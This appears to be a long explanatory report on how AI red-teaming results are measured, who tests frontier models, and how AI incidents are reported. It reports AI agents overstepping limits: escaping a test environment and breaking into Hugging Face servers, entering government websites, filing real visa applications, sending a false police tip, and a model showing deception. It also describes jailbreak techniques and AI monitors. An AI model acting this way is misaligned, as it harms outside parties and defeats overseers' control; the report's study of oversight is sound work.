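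The most likely reason is that some requests or attacks are much more promising than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own probability of success. It uses a small number of attempts per request to estimate how these probabilities vary, then predicts the success rate for a larger number. Suppose that the 1.4% came from 14 requests in 1,000 that always succeed and 986 that never do. A hundred attempts at each request would still succeed on only 1.4% of them. If attackers simply repeat the same attack, an average success rate of 1.4% per attempt can lead to success on at most 76% of requests after a hundred attempts.

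Attackers who learn from each refusal could succeed more often. They may also stop early because they lose patience or the provider notices them. Attackers also vary in skill. In Gray Swan's November contest, about a quarter of participants broke at least one model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages. The contest's overall success rate therefore averages over very different people and would poorly predict how often either a beginner or an expert would succeed.

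### When two attack success rates can be compared

Red team results are often used publicly to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new version is safer than the old one. Comparing two models takes more data than putting a bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

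Collecting more data doesn't make two different quantities comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) argues that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if both rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and both measure those quantities accurately. In the paper's analogy, red teamers regularly do the equivalent of comparing the share of patients who survived two years on a new drug with the share who survived three years on the old one.

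Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak whose inventors reported a success rate of 89% against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival technique. The new technique sampled 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival technique sampled only one. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 independent tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. The new technique may still be better, but these figures can't prove it. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a test in which they asked a smaller Llama 2 model the original harmful questions 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as harmful. Many published jailbreaks score lower than that against the same model.

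*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule, counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. If an attack works 90% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will almost always succeed, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time. Both measures are reasonable, and a paper could call either one the attack success rate.

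Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request repeatedly with one that wraps it in layers of science fiction. The rewriting attack scored 64% and the science fiction attack 32% when the first had up to 25 answers per request and the second had one. When each had up to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the science fiction attack 66%. The change also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The form of the attack can also affect how models rank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

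The second condition mostly concerns the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. A judge that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a success rate of 96.0%. The rate fell to 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of 50 only repeated the request in English, because the model had treated the task as translation.

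Less extreme disagreements between judges can still change a conclusion. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges from published research to identical answers from two Llama models. For one attack, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human reader and six of the judges found almost no difference between the models, but one of the other two judges rated the older model as more vulnerable and the other rated the newer one as more vulnerable. OpenAI's moderation tool judged the newer model especially harshly, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Of the 76 red teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

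A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look less safe, because it may miss more failures on one model and wrongly flag more harmless answers on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Suppose the judge catches 76% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless answers. It would report failure rates of 46% and 60% for two equally safe models. Testers can look for this problem by checking a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model.

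The prompts may be invalid too. In one large study, the "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe.

None of this affects red teaming that aims only to find flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that such an exercise can prove that a flaw exists, which requires neither a rate nor a comparison.

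### From a harmful answer to actual harm

Even a correctly measured success rate shows only how often a model gives harmful answers, not how often those answers lead to injury. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red teams stop as soon as harmful text appears, without asking whether anyone could use it. Red teams also seldom establish what the same person could have done with a search engine. If that person could have done just as much, the jailbreak is real but adds almost no danger.

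As an alternative, the researchers propose an experiment with people. One group attempts a task with ordinary tools, and another attempts it with those tools and the AI model. The model also attempts the task alone, to show whether the people contribute anything. The researchers define harmful capability uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 5% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the uplift is 4.

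This comes much closer to what the public wants to know, but researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. The volunteers do a harmless substitute task instead, which may be easier or harder than the real one. The ratio also doesn't show the scale of the danger. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has made something possible that wasn't before, but in a small study it could easily be chance. By the same rule that applies to clean red team results, zero successes among 20 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

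Studies of this kind take months, and the existing ones, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have mostly been too small or lacked a proper comparison group, according to Vaccaro and colleagues. Red teaming will probably remain the faster way to find out which models and dangers deserve such a study.

### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The paper examined six exercises on early chatbots and other language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, along with more than 100 research papers. It found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what to report. Crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task concentrated on harms that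 were easy to produce. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and it was often hard to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. The paper warned that red teaming could become a stamp of approval.

Feffer and colleagues called the red teaming evaluations "necessary but perhaps insufficient tests of safety". Every one had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

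Kaur, writing two years later, accepts the methodological criticisms of red teaming but argues that some people conclude too much from them. For common harms, a few hundred well-chosen prompts can justify a substantial change of belief, and a developer can calculate the size of that change in advance. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety tests are worthless in principle, but a weaker answer to Feffer and colleagues, who mainly criticized what companies did with their tests and how little they disclosed. Kaur largely agrees with them about disclosure. In nine documents that AI companies published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials, and none that gave enough information to correct for related prompts.

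Reporting has improved in places since then. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives attack success rates by setting, by number of attempts and with or without safeguards. This breakdown lets readers see that a perfect score in one setting meant little in another. But red teaming can still serve as an approval stamp, because a company can publish detailed figures and release the model whatever they are. Kaur proposes that developers commit publicly, before testing, to the harms they will look for, the failure rate they aim to detect and the result that would change their decision. An outsider could then check whether the company had kept to its own rule.

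## Who runs the tests and who can check them

A developer that publicly commits to a release rule before testing usually still chooses the testers, decides what they may look at and sees the findings first. Each of these affects how much a clean result should reassure an outsider, even when the testers are skilled and honest.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers largely control outside evaluation, including who does the testing and what the public learns. The researchers work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so they would gain from stricter rules. But their description matches what Brundage and colleagues, who also want more auditing, found at the end of 2025: participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill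 for access and sometimes for money.

### The terms of a test

A testing firm that wants more work from a client has a reason not to embarrass it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a separate fund, whose administrator would assign the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they concluded. Evaluators would still have other ties to developers, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. The two groups often share friends and ideas about which risks matter, so they could overlook the same danger even if the evaluators had no financial reason to do so.

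The choice of what to test can matter as much as who pays for the testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 25% for third-party replication of the company's tests. OpenAI promised outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it decided that a release warranted them, and then only "when available and feasible". That wording would let a company skip the test it was most likely to fail, though it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that red teaming helps companies make their safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators, even though no amount of testing can guarantee those claims. This seems most likely when the company chooses what to test, because even an honest tester may then report reassuring results about something that hardly matters.

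A tester's access limits which flaws they can find. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators of frontier AI have had no access to developers' live internal systems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An evaluator with access only to the public product could not have examined that environment.

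Developers also often give outsiders very little time. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each day of finding a model's one serious flaw. It will miss the flaw 90% of the time if it has one day, but only about 12% of the time if it has 20 days. The developer could write "outside experts found no serious flaws" in its system card after either test.

Whoever holds the right to publish decides whether readers see all the results or a selection. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing an outside test and an acceptable model has an 80% chance. One clean report should then lower a reader's estimate that the model is dangerous from 50% to 20%. But if the developer quietly commissions three such tests from separate teams and publishes only a clean report, a dangerous model will get at least one 49% of the time and an acceptable model 99% of the time. A reader who knew this should lower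 the estimate only to 33%. With ten tests, the estimate should fall only to 47%, so the published report would be almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

These rates are invented, but the problem is hard to rule out from public documents. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes leave out the names of the outside evaluators, so readers cannot find out whether anyone else tested the model and got a worse result. Letting testers publish their results solves the problem only if the developer also names every tester it hired.

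A developer may also receive a serious finding and release the model anyway. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how companies should disclose outside findings or act on them. Kalkar and colleagues want the company to fix each problem or explain why it disputes the finding. The evaluator would then test any fixes, and a panel of other evaluators would review disputed findings. Unresolved problems would stay visible in the record.

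From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for an "independent audit of compliance" with the state's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a company follows these rules without confirming that its model is safe. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require any developer to use them.

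### Who the testers are

The main kinds of tester differ in who pays them, what they can see and who controls the results, though the details vary by agreement.

| Tester | Who usually pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The developer | The deepest, including unreleased models | The developer |
| Paid outsiders | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract |
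| Invited evaluators such as METR | Donors, and sometimes the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law demands more | The government, within any agreement |
| Researchers with no agreement | Universities, grants or the researchers themselves | The public product or downloadable weights | The researchers, who risk losing their accounts |

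In-house teams are the least independent testers but can have the most influence. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

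None of the six early red teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed had led a company to withhold a model, so the Astra decision is an important counterexample. It is also more convincing than a statement of good intentions, because giving up a planned release is expensive and a careless company would be less likely to do it. But OpenAI was also under other pressure. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Without these pressures, the same test results might not have stopped the release. The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can change what it does, but an outsider would need the bar and the model's scores to check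 whether the company applies it consistently.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates paid contractors, which it calls second parties, from third parties with no commercial tie to the developer. It credits third parties with greater independence, more varied backgrounds and much larger numbers, since thousands of people are willing to test models. Microsoft tries to get some of that variety by invitation through its External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. The partnership could easily find flaws that Microsoft's staff would miss, for example in languages they don't speak. It is weaker evidence of independence than third-party testing, because Microsoft runs the programme.

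### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, with "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release. Embedding addresses the access problem, since an evaluator who works like an employee could watch how the developer's safeguards operate day to day. Kalkar and colleagues worry that it also makes evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal. Anthropic later set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues classify as evaluation that the developer commissions and pays for. Under the California report's definition, that makes Accenture a second party, regardless of how much access it has. By October, there were already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

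The evaluator also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

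OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

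These accounts don't show who is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The firings came after METR's report, so they can't have silenced anyone who spoke to METR for it. But they may make employees more cautious with the next evaluator, and readers of the next report couldn't tell what those employees left out. A company needs some limits on what its staff disclose, but a dispute like this would be easier to judge if the company and the evaluator had agreed in writing beforehand what employees could share. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with a plan that lists the information an evaluation needs, including interviews with staff, and an arbitrator who could settle disputes over access.

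### Government testers

A government institute has no product to sell and can draw on secret knowledge of how hostile states operate, which is especially useful for testing an AI model's hacking ability. It may still have other interests, such as wanting its country's companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models by August 2026. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June. The tests are meant to measure how much a model could help an attacker before it is released to the public. Because they are voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing result can opt out, which limits what the results can show about the industry as a whole. The framework also covers only hacking, so a model found to pose little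 hacking risk could still help someone make a biological weapon.

The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI studies several kinds of severe risk and, by agreement with developers, tests their models before release. It is a research body rather than a regulator, so it can warn a company about a flaw but can't stop the company from releasing the model.

### Testing without permission

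Researchers who have no agreement with a company have the most freedom to choose what they test and report what they find, but their tests often break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends much the same requests as a criminal would. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits.

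Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI systems. A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its policy for disclosing flaws. Good faith means, roughly, that they test to find or fix a flaw, take care not to hurt anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. A technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts, since a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose access in the middle of a study.

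If companies protect researchers from suspension, attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits screen applicants for protected accounts, or keep their ordinary enforcement and let researchers appeal against mistaken suspensions through a transparent process. Outside screening would also reduce favouritism. Companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but applicants had a strong impression that it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

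The evidence for these problems came partly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problems were. It suggests that the public record of flaws may be skewed. Researchers who fear repercussions have a reason to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of images, and those unsure what they may publish might share their findings only with close contacts. A lack of published attacks on a sensitive subject may therefore mean that few people were willing to try.

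Safe harbour has been slow to spread. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still describes it as something some researchers have proposed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing a model.

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. In coordinated disclosure, which is common in computer security, the researcher tells the developer privately, gives it an agreed time to fix the flaw and then publishes. The deadline gives the developer a reason to act, while the delay keeps the method away from attackers. AI makes this harder because the same attack often works on several companies' models. If the researcher tells only one developer, the others will still be exposed when the method is published. The California report calls for a system to pass findings on to everyone affected.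 Without one, researchers have to negotiate with each company separately, and they may have little leverage. Gleave complains that developers set their own timelines and don't promise to act.

### What a system card should state

A system card can't make a test independent, but it can let readers judge how independent the test was. For each test, it should state:

- the exact version that the testers used, which safeguards were on, and whether the testers could see the model's reasoning, its logs or the company's internal systems
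- how many people took part, how many hours they worked and how long before release they started
- which attackers and harms they looked for, who chose them, and which tests they planned before seeing any results
- what nobody tested, and what information the testers requested but did not get
- what the developer changed afterwards, whether the testers tried their attacks again, and which findings the developer disputes
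- who paid, whether the developer could edit, delay or block publication, and where to find the testers' own report.

An entry might read: "Six outside testers spent 240 hours on the release version with its filters off. We chose the subject, refused their request for training data and had no veto over their report." A reader could tell that the test didn't measure the filters and that the testers were free to contradict the company.

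Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a finding, so that a company can't get a better result by withholding information. They would limit every finding to the version and uses that the evaluators examined. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without letting outsiders retest them, so companies should state in the system card when a result comes from a version that customers no longer use.

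## How an AI incident becomes a shared record

A system card reports the tests a developer planned. Developers also learn about their models from unexpected failures, but outsiders hear about a failure only if someone notices it, keeps the evidence and decides to share it.

Anthropic disclosed one such failure in October 2026. It had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in, but the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

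### What the federal guidance counts as an incident

Later that month, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which includes definitions that help to classify such an event. It sets out voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The agencies are NIST, which develops technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which helps to defend civilian networks. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI.

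The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent, the agent's actions count as instructed, so they can't be the primary cause of a control incident. The limits may be implicit, so Anthropic wouldn't have needed a written rule against filing real visa applications. An event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company.

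A near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An agent that finds an open route from its test environment to the internet, but loses it when an engineer happens to restart the machine, would probably qualify.

A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information, while a control incident comes from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's server without being told to causes both. A thief who copies a model's weights causes only a cybersecurity incident. Hoefer treats the visa applications as a likely control incident but not a conventional intrusion. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident already includes events that "imminently" jeopardise a system, so the same close call could be a full cybersecurity incident but only a control near miss.

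The guidance doesn't define how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and the agencies leave a common severity score to future work. Two companies could therefore log the same event differently and both claim to follow the guidance. The agencies' descriptions also vary. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company could read that as excluding an agent that only disabled a monitor inside its test environment, which the guidance would include.

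These definitions are also much narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues used in 2020, which covered any undesired behaviour that causes or could cause harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice hasn't breached any control, so a developer could truthfully report no control incidents in a year when its products hurt many people.

### From the event to the report

The agencies group their ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Much of the preparation is meant to prevent incidents. The agencies say developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to a list of approved network destinations, and assume that they will frequently find and exploit any mistake in the setup. To make it more likely that an incident will leave a usable record, the agencies also want developers to write down their criteria and severity scores in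 advance, run drills, and set up a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them.

Outsiders may well notice an AI incident before the developer does. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone and ask developers to validate the monitors they use.

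Slow detection can also make a reporting deadline meaningless. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. If the deadline runs from detection, a company with worse monitoring has longer after an incident to report it.

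Once someone notices the event, the developer has to preserve the evidence. An ordinary server log might show only that a form was submitted. To work out why, investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the tools it had, each action it took and any reasoning it wrote down. Running the model again may not reproduce what it did, because its behaviour is partly random.

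The agencies also ask for tamper-resistant logs. A common technique gives each entry a cryptographic fingerprint computed from its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone edits an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. A company could still rewrite the log and recompute every fingerprint, so an outsider relying on the log needs a copy of a recent fingerprint saved before any dispute. Even with that copy, the outsider can't use the log to find events the company never recorded.

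An incident's classification determines who deals with it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), by Sean McGregor, who runs the organisation behind the public AI Incident Database, separates security incidents, where someone attacks an AI system, from misuse, where someone uses one to do harm, and accidents, where nobody intends harm. The boundaries depend partly on the developer's rules. If someone misuses a hosted model by getting it to answer a request it is not supposed to answer, McGregor counts the misuse as a security incident too. If the model had no such rule, the same conversation would only be misuse.

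People affected by an incident need to know early, often before anyone understands the cause, so they can cancel a false application or change a stolen password. They may not be able to work out whose agent was responsible. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

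The investigation then looks for causes that someone can fix. In the visa case, the immediate trigger was a form that didn't load, but repairing it wouldn't explain why a model in a practice exercise could reach a live government site, why no monitor stopped it after the first application, or why it treated the real site as an acceptable substitute. Engineers can probably answer the first two questions from the setup and the logs. The third may have no certain answer because an AI system's underlying causes are difficult to infer from what people can observe, as Carnegie Mellon University (2026) points out in slides on incident documentation. GovAI wants independent investigators for sufficiently serious events, partly because the existing voluntary investigations had a limited scope and left important questions open.

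The agencies ask the developer to verify and strengthen the agent's containment before the agent resumes work. They also want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. The developer writes up the causes and fixes in an after-action report. It can then send the findings to the government, publish them, or share them in confidence.

Other developers can use the result to check whether their own practice environments fall back on the live internet. An evaluator could turn it into a test by deliberately breaking a practice form and watching what the model does. Comparing many such reports requires common fields, which ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard in preparation, is meant to supply. A NIST presentation on the standard lists the existing schemes that the standard's drafters have examined, including those for medical devices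 and unsafe consumer products.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Suppose five rival developers each have one incident. A company that reports its incident loses 3 units through bad press, lost customers and legal fees, and saves each of the four others 1 unit, because they avoid the same mistake. If everyone reports, each company loses 3 and gains 4. But a company that keeps quiet while the others report gains 4 and loses nothing. If all five keep quiet for this reason, they all miss the net gain of 1 unit they would have had by reporting.

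These numbers are invented, but companies do take risks when they share incidents. A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. McGregor thinks this overlap with product liability makes accidents politically difficult to share. Security flaws are commercially simpler to share, and companies already collaborate on them. One likely reason is that a company can blame an attacker for a security incident, whereas reporting an accident means blaming its own product.

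Anonymity reduces what a company loses by reporting. In the example, the loss might fall from 3 to 1, but the company would still do better to keep quiet, because it gains nothing from its own report. Anonymity also requires someone all the companies trust to remove the names. MITRE, an American non-profit, does this for attacks on AI systems. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, companies can confidentially report model tampering, voice cloning and similar malicious acts to MITRE's sharing site. These categories don't include the accidents that companies have most reason to hide.

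A better design would also give something to whoever reports. Aviation has had one for 50 years.

### The aviation model

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the TWA crew.

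The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others in aviation send their reports directly to NASA rather than through their employers. NASA's analysts read each report, may phone the reporter for details, and then remove names and other identifying facts. They send back a dated slip that proves the person filed. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it but will waive the penalty, provided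 the violation was unintentional, the person reported it within ten days and they had no violation in the previous five years. A few other conditions apply, for example on competence. Pilots therefore benefit personally from reporting, which anonymity alone would not achieve.

NASA publishes the anonymised reports in a searchable database and discusses selected ones in a monthly newsletter. When a report points to an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix the problem.

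In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for AI incident reporting, citing aviation as a model. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of incident, exchange reports securely and find out what works before building anything larger. Wong wanted to include near misses that businesses and governments encounter as users, since most knowledge about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers.

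Several features of NASA's system would be hard to copy. The FAA's promise to waive penalties is valuable to pilots because the penalties they fear most come from the FAA. An AI developer also fears lawsuits and the reactions of customers and investors, and no single agency can protect it from all of these. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbour arrangements for candid, early reports, but these would probably need legislation to cover private lawsuits. Individual employees could report instead of companies, but they would need protection from their employers as well as from the state.

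Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI incident reports than in aviation reports, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If a report described an agent that filed visa applications, few companies could be the source, even with the name removed. Removing enough detail to hide the company might leave nothing other engineers could use. Developers may also take months to learn what an agent did, whereas a pilot usually knows at once that the aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude.

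Anonymity also conflicts with using incident reports as evidence about particular developers. Every developer can learn from an anonymised report how to prevent a failure, but outsiders can't learn which company had the failure or how well it responded. A government that wants both learning and accountability would need a confidential channel as well as named reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends something close to this, with mandatory reporting for defined incidents, a voluntary channel for others and a third channel open to the public.

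### Exchanges among companies and their own disclosures

A private exchange can change the incentives by giving the benefits only to its members. In the example above, a company that expected to lose the 4 units if it kept quiet would rather give up 3 and report. This works only if the other members can tell when a company is holding something back.

The Frontier Model Forum runs the best-established information exchange among frontier developers. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement its members signed in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and worrying capabilities. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Meserole (2026), the forum's director, named six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or DeepSeek, among others.

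The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't check how much each company contributed. A member could report an agent's escape as a sign of "model autonomy", one of the capabilities the agreement covers, but none of the agreement's three categories is specifically about a developer's own mistakes.

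The Frontier Model Forum plays no part in mandatory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuous exchange among many parties from formal notices to an authority, and warns governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. The warning serves the forum's members, but it is also sensible. Company lawyers would probably stop engineers from sharing jailbreaks with rivals if each one could start a legal deadline.

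More exchanges may follow. In August, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

Companies can also publish incidents under their own procedures. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, such as models acting without authorisation or evading oversight, and disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Because these disclosures name the company, they can count as evidence about its conduct, unlike anonymous reports. But OpenAI decides which cases meet its criteria, so the list may be incomplete.

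### The public collections

Anyone can consult the public databases, which depend largely on journalists to find incidents. Anyone can also submit a report to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review the submissions and group reports about the same event. In May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, about four per incident. Its editor, Atherton (2026), reports that it added 148 incidents between May and July, though some of the events were much older.

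The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses software to find events in the news. AIAAIC, an independent project that began in 2019, also accepts controversies about AI and other automated systems. MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and severity of harm.

| Collection | Source of entries | What it includes | Size |
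|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research, mostly from news | Real-world harms and near harms from deployed AI | Incident numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News articles, processed mostly by software | Harms from AI, and hazards that could lead to harm | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | News and other public sources, chosen by people | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | More than 1,000 entries (2024) |
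| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same incidents, classified by a language model | More than 1,200 incidents (2025) |

The OECD's total is more than eleven times the AI Incident Database's. The OECD counts hazards as well as incidents, and software can process far more articles than a few editors can, so the totals don't show how much more harm it has found. Adding the four totals together would count many events more than once.

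The Federation of American Scientists thinks incidents reported in the media are probably a small fraction of the total. The media are especially likely to miss events inside AI companies. Under the federal guidance, an agent's near escape from a test environment is a near miss worth reporting, but no journalist can write about it until someone at the company discloses it. Even then, it may not qualify for the AI Incident Database, which covers harms and near harms from deployed AI systems.

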